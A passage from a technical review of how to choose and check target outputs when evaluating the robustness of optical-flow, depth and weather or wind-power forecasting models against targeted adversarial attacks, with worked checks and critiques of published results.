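The choice of target also changed the order of the networks. PWCNet was the second hardest of five networks to push to zero flow, ending 4.3 pixels away, but the easiest to push to negative flow, ending 13.4 pixels away. RAFT ranked in the middle for zero flow and was the hardest to push to negative flow. These rankings need some caution because each network starts from its own clean output and the attack's settings also affect the result. In one version of the negative-flow attack on RAFT, doubling the penalty's weight reduced the remaining distance from 22.5 to 19.9 pixels, so a gap of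 two or three pixels between networks could come from the attack alone.

With a much larger budget (ε₂ = 0.1), the differences mostly disappeared. On all five networks, the attack then came close to every target, including a flow field from an unrelated animated film.

### The argument that the target hardly matters

Schmalfuss and colleagues nevertheless argue that for general robustness "the specific target is of minor importance". A robust network's output should not change much when its input barely changes, whatever the new output is. They therefore measure robustness as the distance between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked inputs. They leave the true motion out of this measure, partly because accuracy is a separate quality and partly because nobody knows the true motion in an altered video.

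The distance between the target and the clean forecast matters mathematically because a limit on how far an attack can move the forecast rules out a very large set of targets at once. Suppose no change within the budget can move a wind power forecast by more than 0.05 of capacity. Any attack must then end at least 0.35 short of a target that is 0.4 away from the clean forecast. The same holds for every other target at that distance, whatever its shape.

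But that number has to be the largest possible movement, and an attack may find only a smaller one. In the RAFT experiment, replacing the zero-flow target with negative flow produced a larger movement. The target therefore matters even for the authors' own measure, because it affects how much of the possible movement the attack finds.

The zero-flow target limits how far an attack moves the output, which weakens it as a test of robustness. Once an attack has reduced every arrow to zero, the output has moved by exactly the length of the original arrows, and a larger budget won't move it further. The paper's experiments showed this levelling off at larger budgets. The limit also affects the paper's comparison of networks, which uses the zero-flow target and rates SpyNet as the most robust and RAFT and GMA, two accurate networks, as the least. SpyNet's arrows before an attack appear to be only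 about half as long as RAFT's, since a weaker attack that moved the outputs by only a few pixels left SpyNet 14.6 pixels from zero flow and RAFT 28.9. A completely successful attack would therefore move SpyNet's output only about half as far as RAFT's, so part of SpyNet's lead may come from the target.

The attack that moves the output the most need not reach its target. When the authors used a loss that measures only the direction of the arrows, one version of the negative-flow attack moved RAFT's output by 81 pixels but left it 129 pixels from the target, twice as far away as at the start. The loss ignores length, so nothing stopped the arrows from growing. The authors reject this result as a failure to converge, which is fair for a targeted attack, but it still counts as a measure of how far the output can move. An evaluator who only wants to know the largest movement should maximise it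 directly.

### Equal movements can have different consequences

Two changes of the same size in a model's output can differ greatly in the harm they cause, so an evaluator usually wants to know more than how far the output can move. Tan and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. An attack that maximises the prediction error might make a car appear to drift into an adjacent lane, which may not endanger anyone. A targeted attack could instead make it appear to accelerate into the gap between two other cars, and their drivers or control systems might brake, speed up or swerve out of the lane in response.

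They give a second example in which the direction of the error determines whether an attack succeeds. A security drone predicts the paths of other drones and raises an alarm if one seems to be heading for a restricted area. An intruder wants the predicted path to lead away from that area, since an equally large error towards it would set off the alarm.

Where the output changes also matters. Wong and colleagues made pedestrians and cyclists disappear from depth maps by targeting maps in which the surrounding background filled the gap. Suppose a pedestrian 10 m away covers 1% of an image, and the attack replaces them with background 40 m away. The average depth changes by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 m. Making an entire scene with an average depth of 20 m appear 5% further away changes it by 1 m. A severity score based on the average change in depth would be more than three times as high for the second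 attack, although the first could cause a car to hit someone.

An untargeted attack won't necessarily produce the missing pedestrian, because it maximizes the total error, and a small object adds little to that. Evaluators could give people more weight in the loss, but they would then be deciding which errors matter, which is already part of choosing a target.

Pushing an output away from its original value can conflict with pulling it towards a target. Wong and colleagues tried an attack on their depth models that combines both goals. They borrowed it from image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel. The combination works for classes because lowering the probability of the original class raises the probability of the others. In regression, the push away from the original depth carried the output past the target, and the combined attack consistently had higher errors than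 one that only aimed at the target.

### When an untargeted test is enough

For a model with a single output, an untargeted test is enough as long as it covers both increases and decreases in the prediction. A single attack may cover only one of these.

For a model with many outputs, an untargeted test is sufficient if it shows that the model fails badly and the evaluator only needs to decide whether to use it. The untargeted attack on the original wind power CNN gave an operator enough reason to reject the model without also testing a zigzag target. The result doesn't prove that an attacker can choose the predicted curve, but that would matter only for estimating what an attacker could gain.

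An untargeted test can also be enough at the other extreme, when attacks can barely change the model's output. Showing this takes stronger evidence, because a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail. Ideally, the evaluator has a mathematical proof of the largest possible change. Otherwise, several strong attacks should all produce changes too small to cause harm in any direction. A single untargeted attack was not enough for the adversarially trained wind power CNN, since most of the hand-picked targets caused larger errors.

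Most models that developers have tried to protect fall between these extremes. An attacker can move their outputs far enough to cause harm in some directions but not in others, and the average or maximum movement doesn't show which. The evaluator needs targets to find out, and should report each target's distance from the clean output as well as the distance left after the attack. Without the first distance, readers can't tell whether a large remaining distance means that the model is robust or that the target was far away to begin with.

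The choice of target also affects comparisons between models. With zero flow or negative flow as the target, the distance to the target depends on each model's clean output, so an attack has to move some models' outputs further than others. An evaluator can place the target at the same distance from every clean output, or report both how far the output moved and what share of the distance to the target it covered. Testing targets in several directions at the same distance would then show whether a model is weak in general or only towards certain outputs.

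Choosing those directions is a separate problem. Tan and colleagues leave the design of target paths that would provoke unsafe decisions to future work.

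## What makes a target realistic for an application?

Before evaluators can generate targets automatically, they need to define a good one. The "realistic, application-specific" targets that Heinrich and colleagues asked for have to meet four separate requirements:

- The output is possible in itself. A national wind fleet can't jump from 20% to 80% of capacity and back every hour.
- The output is believable given what else the user knows that day. A forecast of high wind power looks wrong if the weather service predicts calm.
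- The output would help an attacker or hurt a user.
- An attacker can push the model to this output within the perturbation budget.

A target can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The attack on the wind power CNN easily made it forecast a zigzag that no national wind fleet could generate. The clean forecast, which the model outputs without any attack, is usually possible and believable but would do no harm as a target.

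A plausible target is possible and believable, and a computer can check much of this against past records. The harm a target could cause depends on who uses the forecast and what they do with it. Whether a target is attainable depends on the model and the attack budget, so a target can still be realistic even if an attack on the model fails to reach it.

### Realistic targets and realistic inputs

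Most papers that measure realism measure it on the altered input. Deng and colleagues, for example, want altered weather data to keep the original's patterns over space and time. In their tests on North American temperatures, their attack changed the data's correlations over time by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.104 for the attack from the wind power study. This suggests that the tampering would be harder to spot in the weather data, but it doesn't show that anyone would believe the resulting forecast.

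An unrealistic forecast can come from realistic input, as the CNN's zigzag did. The LSTM, by contrast, matched its target curve only after wind speeds were changed by up to about 10 m/s, so even an ordinary-looking forecast would have required absurd weather data. The two problems also need different defences, because software can screen the incoming weather data, while a grid operator looks at eight forecast values and will probably never inspect 42,500 wind speeds.

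### Checking whether an output is possible

The simplest check is whether each value is physically possible. Rainfall can't be negative, and wind power should lie between zero and full capacity, although IEA Wind TCP's *Variability and Predictability of Large-Scale Wind Power* (2025) notes that output in a small area can sometimes exceed installed capacity. Over a large area, the actual range is much narrower. The European Union's combined wind output in 2017 stayed between 5% and 52% of capacity, according to VTT, Finland's technical research centre. A range check considers each hour separately, so it accepts allowed values in any order.

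A ramp check limits how fast the output may change. For a gap of k hours, the target must satisfy

|yₕ₊ₖ − yₕ| ≤ rₖ for every hour h

where the evaluator takes the limit rₖ from past records, often with separate limits for rises and falls. VTT gives figures for Germany's national wind fleet from January 2012 to April 2015, based on an analysis by Fraunhofer IEE, the institute behind the wind power study. The largest rise was 12.5% of capacity within one hour and 38% within five hours. The largest fall was 11.9% within one hour and 45% within five.

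Faulty data could have caused the most extreme values, so the analysis also gives limits that only one change in 10,000 exceeded in each direction. For one-hour changes, the limit is 10.4% for both rises and falls. For five-hour changes, it is 33.7% for rises and 38% for falls.

The table applies these limits to three targets, each with eight hourly values. Eight values have seven steps between them, so a steady rise from 20% to 80% is 60/7 ≈ 8.6 percentage points per hour.

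| Target for the German fleet | Largest change in 1 hour (limit 10.4) | Largest rise in 5 hours (limit 33.7) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag between 20% and 80% | 60 | 60 | Fails both |
| Steady rise from 20% to 80% | 8.6 | 42.9 | Fails over 5 hours |
| Steady rise from 20% to 60% | 5.7 | 28.6 | Passes both |

All three targets stay within the physical range. The zigzag needs hourly changes almost five times as large as any on record. The rise to 80% looks acceptable from one hour to the next, but the fleet never kept up that pace for five hours.

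These limits apply only to the German fleet. Portugal's wind power has changed by as much as 24.6% of capacity in one hour and 63.6% in five hours, so the rise to 80% could be realistic there. In the Belgian offshore zone, where the wind farms stand close together, storms can change output by nearly 50% of capacity within 30 minutes, according to *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025). Applying the German limits there would exclude real events.

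The limits also depend on which years the record covers. *Variability in large-scale wind power generation* (Kiviluoma, Holttinen and colleagues, 2015) puts the largest hourly change in Germany, Spain and Sweden below 10%, but the German fleet had a 12.5% rise during a storm in February 2014.

A ramp check can still pass a strange sequence of small changes. A zigzag between 35% and 45% stays within both German limits, although the whole fleet would have to reverse direction every hour. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself, can reveal this. For a delay of one hour, it is

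ρ₁ = Σ (yₕ − ȳ)(yₕ₊₁ − ȳ) / Σ (yₕ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the eight values and the upper sum covers the seven pairs of neighbouring hours. Every eight-hour zigzag between two levels has an autocorrelation of −0.875, and every steady rise has 0.625. The evaluator can compare the target's value with those of real eight-hour periods, which vary widely because each has so few points.

Autocorrelation does not measure how large the changes in a forecast are. A zigzag between 40% and 41% scores the same as one between 20% and 80%, and a climb from zero to full capacity scores the same as a gentle rise. For a constant forecast, both sums are zero, so the autocorrelation is undefined.

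Moran's I applies the same idea to maps by measuring whether nearby places have similar values:

I = (N / W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

N is the number of cells in the map, wᵢⱼ is the weight for each pair of cells, and W is the sum of the weights. Deng and colleagues give closer pairs more weight. A simpler version uses a weight of 1 for pairs that share an edge and 0 for all others. With those weights, a 4 by 4 rain map with one wet half and one dry half has a Moran's I of 0.67, while a chessboard of wet and dry cells has −1.

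A rain map is probably unrealistic if its value for this version of Moran's I is far below those of past maps. But a normal value doesn't show that the rain is in a sensible place. Turning a map upside down doesn't change the value, so the upside-down street scenes that Wong and colleagues used as targets would pass this test.

### Likelihood and classifier checks

Evaluators can also fit a probability model to past outcomes and calculate the target's likelihood, which measures how probable that curve is under the model compared with other curves. The likelihood can combine range, ramps and autocorrelation in one number, but it can mislead if the probability model is poor.

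If an evaluator assumes that hourly changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% of capacity, a rise of more than 10.4% should happen about once in ten million hours, but in the German records it happened about once in 10,000. *Short term fluctuations of wind and solar power systems* (2016) confirms that changes in national wind power are not normally distributed in Germany or Ireland. Kiviluoma and colleagues found that successive ramps are correlated and depend on the current level of output, so a model that treats each hour's change as independent can misestimate a long rise in output.

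A very high likelihood can also indicate that a target is unrealistic. Under a normal distribution, the most likely curve is the average of all possible curves, which is smoother than the curve for almost any real day.

The last check uses a classifier, a model that learns to tell generated series from real ones. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) describes a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic days. An accuracy near 1 means the synthetic days are easy to recognise, while 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for. However, an accuracy of 0.5 could also mean the classifier is too weak or had too little training data.

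*Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (2026) points out that exact copies of real records would also pass, so it compares each synthetic series with all the originals and records the highest correlation. Copying is a serious flaw in synthetic data but matters less for adversarial targets, since a curve that the fleet once produced is certainly possible.

*Validation Methods for Energy Time Series Scenarios from Deep Generative Models* (Cramer, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers check generated wind, solar and electricity price series. Most researchers compared the distributions of values on a linear scale, which hides differences among rare values. Cramer and colleagues conclude that no single method is sufficient. Their review covers series generated without information about a particular day, and they warn that next-day forecasts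 may need different checks.

### Checking a target against the day

The steady rise from 20% to 60% passes the range and ramp checks. Suppose the German fleet is now producing 18% of capacity and the weather service predicts that the wind will die down within the hour and stay calm until evening. The target follows smoothly from the current output, so it passes even a ramp check that includes the latest measurement, but a grid operator who has seen the forecast would reject it.

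To check this automatically, an evaluator can find past days with similar weather forecasts and see what the fleet produced. If output never exceeded 15% on 200 comparable days, a target that reaches 60% isn't believable. The evaluator can also adapt the earlier checks to the day:

- Ramp limits can depend on the expected wind. Nordic data from VTT show the largest variations when output is around 30% to 70% of capacity and little variation in light winds.
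- They can also depend on the season. Maimó Far, Sweeney and Flynn (2025), in *Wind and solar PV generation ramping events from farm to national level*, simulated Ireland's onshore wind fleet using weather data from 1940 to 2023. Large three-hour ramps were much more common in winter, and the size that occurs about once in ten years was 57% of capacity.
- A classifier can learn from pairs of weather forecasts and power curves. Half the examples match each forecast with what the fleet actually produced, and the other half with a curve from a different day. Every curve is real, so the classifier has to judge whether the curve fits the weather.

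These checks work only if the evaluator knows what information the user has. A grid operator with forecasts from three companies will notice an outlier that someone with a single forecast would accept. The historical comparison also becomes unreliable in unusual weather, when there may be few similar days.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, argue for a simpler criterion, that targets should stay related to the model's own clean forecast because subtle deviations are difficult to detect. This works well if the clean forecast is accurate, since it already reflects the day's weather. But the operator sees only the attacked forecast, so a target can be far from the clean forecast and still be believable.

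### Attacker goals

The threat analysis that Heinrich and colleagues recommend can identify who would profit from a false forecast, which past wind data can't show. It covers who relies on the forecast, what they decide with it, and how someone who would gain from a wrong decision could alter the input. For wind power, an attacker could corrupt public weather data or sell tampered data on future energy data markets.

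Deng and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to influence agricultural markets. A false forecast of heavy rain in a major farming region could lead farmers to delay planting or change their irrigation, and the attacker could profit from investments that gain from the disruption. This scenario specifies much of the target, which must show more rain in that region during the planting season, enough to change farmers' plans. A target generator can then search for plausible rain maps that fit. Deng and colleagues also smooth their targets across neighbouring places and times, which helps avoid isolated spikes.

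A threat analysis covers only the attackers its authors think of, and it still doesn't specify the exact amount of rain to use as a target. Evaluators can narrow down the amount by calculating the decision cost, which is the loss from acting on the forecast, given the true outcome.

### The conflict between typical and harmful targets

If evaluators keep only the most typical targets, they may remove the ones that matter most. Large changes in wind power, for example, are rare but put the most strain on a grid. *Validation of Danish wind time series* (2014) shows that in Denmark, the probability of a four-hour change falls exponentially with its size. In Germany, all 50 of the largest five-hour ramps occurred during storms.

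The probability threshold for rejecting a target should therefore be very low. If only one hourly rise in 10,000 exceeds a limit, the fleet still exceeds it about once every 14 months, because a year has 8,760 hours. A more conventional cut-off of 1% would exclude rises that happen in almost 90 hours each year.

Classifier checks have a similar problem. If an evaluator deliberately includes many storms in the target set, a classifier can recognise targets more often than chance only because storms are rarer in real records. One measure in *STEB* (2025), a comparison of ways to evaluate synthetic time series, counts over-represented groups of similar series, so it would also penalise this target set. Comparing storm targets only with real storms avoids the problem.

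However, an ordinary-looking target can still be harmful, because the harm comes from the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A constant forecast of 20% of capacity is close to the German fleet's average output. On 14 March 2014, the fleet's output fell by 45% of capacity within five hours as a storm front passed. Output must have been at least 45% before the fall, so the constant forecast would have been at least 25 percentage points too low then.

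The conflict is harder to avoid when a target also has to fit the conditions on a particular day, because the information that makes a forecast believable also helps predict the true outcome. If an operator could use other sources to estimate the fleet's output to within 3 points, no believable forecast could be wrong by more than that.

Real forecasts leave more room for error. For storms in Germany in 2012–2015, VTT lists day-ahead errors as large as an overestimate of 19.2% of capacity and an underestimate of 21.5%. Errors in timing also occur without an attack. IEA Wind TCP gives the example of a forecast in which the wind picks up at 10 am when it actually picks up at noon. If the fleet's output will rise steadily from 20% to 60% over the eight-hour forecast, a target with the same rise two hours early would look normal but be about 11 points too high during the climb, an error of almost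 6 GW for a 50 GW fleet.

An attacker has the most freedom when the weather is hard to predict, such as when a low-pressure area is approaching, so evaluators can allow targets to differ more from the expected output on uncertain days than on calm ones. On calm days, an attacker may have to rely on gradual drifts and other subtle, systematic deviations, which Zhang and colleagues point out can accumulate into significant effects. An evaluator who judges each eight-hour target separately would miss this cumulative harm.

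## Can rules applied to the model's own forecast generate targets?

The simplest target generator edits the clean forecast with a formula. It needs no past records or second model, and it produces a new target for every input. The formula can also control how far the target lies from the clean forecast, which fixed curves like those in the wind power study don't allow.

### Scaling, flipping, drift and local offsets

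Zhang and colleagues produce all their targets with one formula:

target(τ) = a · forecast(τ) + c(τ)

Here τ is the forecast step, a multiplies every value, and c(τ) adds an amount that can vary by step. The table applies the formula to a four-hour wind power forecast of (0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50).

| Rule | Settings | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling down | a = 0.5, c = 0 | (0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25) |
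| Scaling up | a = 2, c = 0 | (0.80, 1.00, 1.20, 1.00) |
| Flipping | a = −1, c = 0 | (−0.40, −0.50, −0.60, −0.50) |
| Flipping around half capacity | a = −1, c = 1 | (0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50) |
| Drift | a = 1, c = 0.05τ | (0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.70) |
| Local offset | a = 1, c = 0.20 in the third hour only | (0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.50) |

Two of these targets are impossible. Scaling up takes the third hour above full capacity, and flipping with c = 0 makes the power negative. An evaluator can clip the scaled curve at 1.00 and still have a usable target. Clipping the flipped curve at zero would give four hours of zero power instead of a mirror image of the forecast. Setting c = 1 avoids negative power by flipping the forecast around half capacity.

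Zhang and colleagues define flipping with c = 0. On raw values, this would make forecasts of births or retail sales, both among their datasets, negative. Flipping around the series average would usually avoid this.

Under the formula, a target's ramp, or change from one hour to the next, is a times the forecast's change plus the change in c. Flipping with a = −1 therefore keeps every ramp the same size and reverses its direction. A drift of 0.05 adds 5 percentage points to every hourly change, so the 10-point rises in the example become 15-point rises. That is too fast for the German wind fleet, whose limit was 10.4 points, but well within what Portugal's fleet has done. For Germany, an upward drift applied to this forecast can be at most 0.4 points per hour.

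Drift has the advantage of moving the target the same distance from the clean forecast whatever the weather. Over T steps, a drift of b per step moves the target by b(T + 1)/2 on average, or 0.125 in the example. Scaling moves the target by an amount proportional to the forecast, so doubling a forecast of 0.02 on a calm day adds only 0.02, and doubling a solar forecast at night adds nothing.

The evaluator also has to adjust b to the length of the forecast. A drift of 0.05 per step adds 0.20 after four hours but 2.4 after 48, which is more than twice the wind farm's capacity.

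### How six forecasting models responded

Zhang and colleagues tested their targets on six time-series foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. These models are trained on many kinds of data so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The eight datasets covered road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, other energy data, solar power, weather, retail sales and US births. Each model received the previous 128 values of a series and usually forecast the next 48.

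The researchers attacked four of the models with PGD. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, so PGD has no usable gradient for them. The researchers attacked these two with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries changes in random directions and keeps those that help. They also ran SimBA on the other four models for comparison.

To score a targeted attack, they introduced the relative error deviation, or RED:

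RED = (E(clean forecast, target) − E(attacked forecast, target)) / E(clean forecast, target)

E is an average absolute error, and the denominator again includes a tiny constant. RED is the share of the distance to the target that the attack covered. It is 1 if the attacked forecast matches the target, 0.5 if the attack halves the distance, and 0 if the attack has no effect. It is negative if the attack moves the forecast further from the target.

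The table gives the average RED across the datasets and 16 perturbation budgets.

| Model and attack | Halving | Doubling | Flipping | Drift, 0.05 | Drift, 0.1 | Offset, last quarter | Offset, last half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, PGD | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| TimeMoE, PGD | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −3.76 | −1.54 |
| UniTS, PGD | −0.76 | −0.01 | 0.45 | −0.17 | 0.09 | −6.16 | −2.61 |
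| Moirai, PGD | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| TimesFM, SimBA | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| TimeMoE, SimBA | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.90 | −0.19 |
| UniTS, SimBA | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −5.07 | −2.26 |
| Moirai, SimBA | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Chronos, SimBA | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.61 | −0.49 |
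| TabPFN-TS, SimBA | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −1.07 | −0.15 |

TimesFM was the easiest model to steer. PGD covered between 58% and 80% of the distance to every target that changed the whole curve. Flipping had the lowest RED of these targets but produced the largest movement, because its target was the farthest from the original forecast. A flipped forecast differs from the original by twice the forecast's own size, a doubled one by its full size and a halved one by half. Multiplying these distances by RED shows that TimesFM's forecast came closer to the flipped target by 116% of its own size and closer to the halved target by only 35%.

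Some low scores reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. PGD moved TimeMoE's forecast slightly away from the halved target, while SimBA covered 60% of the distance to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's design, which sends each input through only some of its internal sub-networks, disrupts the gradient that PGD uses.

On UniTS, PGD covered 45% of the distance to the flipped forecast but ended further from the halved forecast than it began. This is odd because the halved forecast lies on the straight line between the clean and flipped forecasts, so an attack that gets well along that line should also be able to pass near the halved forecast. PGD may have overshot it. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of overshooting at larger budgets, where increasing the budget stopped bringing forecasts closer to the target and sometimes pushed them past it.

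#### Why local offsets scored so badly

Attacks did much worse when the target changed only part of the forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth their forecasts over time, which makes it hard to alter one segment without altering the rest. That is plausible, but RED also exaggerates the difference. If a target raises the last quarter of the forecast by 0.2, its average distance from the clean forecast is only 0.05. An accidental change of 0.05 across the whole curve is then as large, on average, as the intended change. For UniTS under PGD, RED improved from −6.16 to −2.61 when the offset covered half the forecast instead of a quarter, roughly what one would expect from doubling the distance.

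The SimBA scores raise a further doubt. Zhang and colleagues say that SimBA keeps a change only if it brings the forecast closer to the target, so the forecast should never finish further away than it started, and RED should never be negative. Small negative scores would be possible if the search used squared error and RED used absolute error. But when the target differs from the forecast by a constant offset over a quarter of its length, the absolute error could at most double, giving a RED of −1. UniTS scored −5.07, so some unreported feature of the experiment probably contributed. The local scores are therefore weak evidence that these targets are hard to reach.

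They also don't show that UniTS is stable. Taken at face value, a RED of −6.16 means that its forecast moved by at least 6.16 times the distance to the target, but not toward it.

The perturbation budget is another reason for caution about the averages. Zhang and colleagues limit the change to each past value to ε times the variance of the series, with ε between 0.25 and 1. Variance has squared units, so the size of the limit relative to the data depends on the units used. If wind power is recorded as a fraction of capacity and has a standard deviation of 0.2, its variance is 0.04, and ε = 1 allows each value to change by 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the same series is recorded in percentages, its standard deviation is 20 and its variance is 400, so ε = 1 allows a change of 400 percentage points. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead would remove the problem.

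Chronos looks the most robust in the table, apart from its local scores, but it faced only a black-box attack. It was almost as fragile as TimesFM in *TS-Fault* (2026), which tests 21 forecasting models on data with structural faults rather than deliberate attacks. TimesFM (555), Chronos (512) and Moirai (366) had the three worst robustness ratios under faults, though they were among the most accurate models on clean data.

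### Changing the weather at one place

A rule for weather maps must specify where the forecast should change, as well as when and by how much. Deng and colleagues build each target for their attack, FABLE, in four steps.

1. Pick a location and a time near the middle of the forecast, which has 12 steps.
2. Check whether the clean forecast there is above a threshold that marks it as extreme.
3. Draw a new value at random from a range that makes an extreme forecast ordinary, or an ordinary one extreme.
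4. Spread the change over neighbouring times and, in some tests, neighbouring places.

Deng and colleagues applied this to two weather datasets. One contains daily rainfall and temperature at 1,320 locations in North America, and the targets were ten large US cities. The other contains temperature and solar radiation at 2,048 points around the world, in six-hour steps, with target locations picked at random. The table gives the ranges, using the percentiles they report for each dataset.

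| Variable | Threshold | Target if the forecast is below it | Target if the forecast is at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, North America | 95th percentile (0.44 kg/m²) | 95th percentile to maximum (0.44 to 10.19 kg/m²) | Minimum to 25th percentile (both 0) |
| Temperature, North America | Median (12.2 °C) | Forecast plus 9 to 10 K | Forecast minus 9 to 10 K |
| Temperature, worldwide | Median (10.1 °C) | Forecast plus 9 to 10 K | Forecast minus 9 to 10 K |
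| Solar radiation, worldwide | Median (2.8 million J/m²) | Forecast plus 3.10 to 3.86 million J/m² | Forecast minus 3.10 to 3.86 million J/m² |

Let Δ be the difference between the new value and the clean forecast at the chosen time, τ₀. The change at the same location at any other time τ is

change(τ) = Δ · exp( −(τ − τ₀)² / σₜ² )

and the change at a point d grid cells away is

change(τ, d) = change(τ) · exp( −d / σ_d )

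The constants σₜ and σ_d set how far the change spreads. With Δ = 10 K and σₜ = 2, the forecast rises by 7.8 K one step before and after τ₀, by 3.7 K two steps away and by 1.1 K three steps away. With σ_d = 1, the four nearest cells rise by 3.7 K at τ₀ and the diagonal ones by 2.4 K.

In the worldwide tests, the change reaches only the eight cells surrounding the city's own. In the North American tests, it affects only the city's own cell, so the target can show a city 10 K warmer than every place around it. Smoothing over time makes the city's temperature curve look natural, but on a map the change would appear as an isolated spot.

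#### Are the ranges realistic?

The temperature rule applies a fixed shift of 9 to 10 K in every season. It treats any temperature above the median for all locations and times of year as extreme, so it always makes a cold January day warmer and a hot July day cooler. In the North American tests, the largest upward shift is from just below 12.2 °C to about 22 °C, and the largest downward shift is from 12.2 °C to about 2 °C. The rule can therefore hide a heatwave or a frost but never create a false one, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who wants a false frost warning, perhaps to raise the price of a crop.

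A threshold for each city and month would fix this. The evaluator could then draw the target from the city's records for that month, such as the hottest 5% of July days, and the local climate would determine the size of the shift.

For solar radiation, the rule can produce targets with sunshine at night. At least a quarter of the recorded values are zero, which is below the median, so the rule adds more than 3 million J/m² to night-time forecasts. Users would also notice the size of the change, which is about 30 times the model's average error. For temperature, the change is about three times the average error of the North American model and five times that of the worldwide model.

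The rainfall range includes events that almost never happen. It extends to 10.19 kg/m², while the 99th percentile is 1.05 kg/m². If targets are drawn uniformly in kg/m², about 94% of the heavy-rain targets exceed the 99th percentile.

#### What the attack achieved

Deng and colleagues had 96 test inputs for each North American variable and 60 for each worldwide variable. With ten cities and five repetitions using new random values, this gave 4,800 test cases per North American variable and 3,000 per worldwide variable.

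FABLE splits the weather data into smooth patterns and fine detail with a wavelet transform, which records the sum and difference of two neighbouring values. The attack leaves the smoothest component unchanged and makes most of its changes in the finest detail, where they disturb the large-scale weather pattern less. Each value could change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, a far looser limit than the 0.15 in the wind power study, although a separate penalty discouraged large changes.

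The next table compares FABLE with PGD and random noise. The error inside the target area measures how far the attacked forecast was from the values the attacker wanted. The error outside it measures unintended changes. Both are sums over many points, in standard deviations, so only figures in the same row and for the same area are comparable.

| Variable | FABLE, inside | PGD, inside | Noise, inside | FABLE, outside | PGD, outside | Noise, outside |
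|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.37 | 0.41 | 2.22 | 1.31 | 9.75 | 287.92 |
| Temperature, worldwide | 3.05 | 0.69 | 37.62 | 21.59 | 36.60 | 6,237.18 |
| Rainfall, North America | 69.37 | 62.97 | 69.03 | 60.93 | 143.96 | 5,143.47 |
| Solar radiation, worldwide | 3.87 | 1.62 | 61.70 | 34.14 | 84.51 | 13,700.44 |

FABLE changed the rest of the map less than PGD on all four variables, but its error inside the target area was larger on three of them, including worldwide temperature, where it was more than four times PGD's. PGD is the better choice for testing whether a model can produce a target at all, and FABLE is better for testing whether an attacker could do it without disturbing other forecasts.

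The rainfall targets seem to have been mostly unattainable. FABLE's error inside the target area was no lower than that of random noise, and PGD's was only 9% lower. Deng and colleagues don't report how far the targets were from the clean forecasts, so nobody can calculate a RED from their results. A likely reason for the failure is that the target range mostly contains record-breaking rain, so the failure doesn't show that the model would resist an attack with a more modest target.

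### Bending a cyclone's track

A weather model outputs many variables at once, and a rule that changes one of them can leave it inconsistent with the others. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) specify the target as a cyclone track instead of editing the forecast maps directly. A separate program, TempestExtremes, extracts cyclone tracks from the maps, so the attack has to find weather that produces the target track. The attacker also does not need much knowledge of meteorology.

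The rule bends the track that the model itself forecast. The target starts at the same point, and each step covers the same distance as the original step, so the storm always moves at a speed the model predicted. Only the direction changes. At each step, the rule gives each of eight compass directions a score:

score = γ₁ · exp(−cos θ) + γ₂ · exp(cos φ)

θ is the angle between that direction and the storm's original movement, and φ is the angle between it and the previous step of the target. The first term is larger for directions that depart from the original track, and the second for those that continue the new one. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance. The rule picks the direction with the highest score and blends it with the original movement.

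The first step has no earlier target step, so only the first term counts, and the rule picks the compass direction closest to the opposite of the original movement. Suppose the storm originally moves one degree on a bearing of 260°, just south of west. The rule picks east, and adding the two movements almost cancels the east–west part, so the storm turns nearly due south, on a bearing of about 175°. A forecaster might find such a sharp turn suspicious, but the rule doesn't check for that or for whether the new path crosses land.

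Deng and colleagues tested the full attack on ten major cyclones, using GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast nine and a half days ahead. They counted a target as reached if at least half of its points matched the predicted track to within 2°. The attack reached 65% of the targets, compared with 4% for an earlier method.

Because the rule starts from the forecast, an evaluator can move the target closer to it in stages. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, the attack missed target tracks averaging 755 km and 480 km from the original but reached those at 240 km and 180 km. This is a single storm, but testing targets at several distances is more informative than testing only one.

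A smooth target doesn't guarantee a smooth attacked forecast. In some versions of the attack, the predicted cyclone zigzagged around the target track. Evaluators therefore need to check that both the target and the attacked forecast are plausible.

### What people still choose

With these rules, nobody has to look at each forecast and sketch a curve, so generating targets for more inputs takes almost no extra work. But people still choose the rules and their settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the values of a, the strength of the drift and the section of the forecast to offset. For FABLE, Deng and colleagues chose the cities, the thresholds, the ranges and the amount of smoothing.

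The general formula is useful only if c(τ) must follow one of a few shapes. If c(τ) can take any value at each step, the formula can produce every possible curve, including the zigzag.

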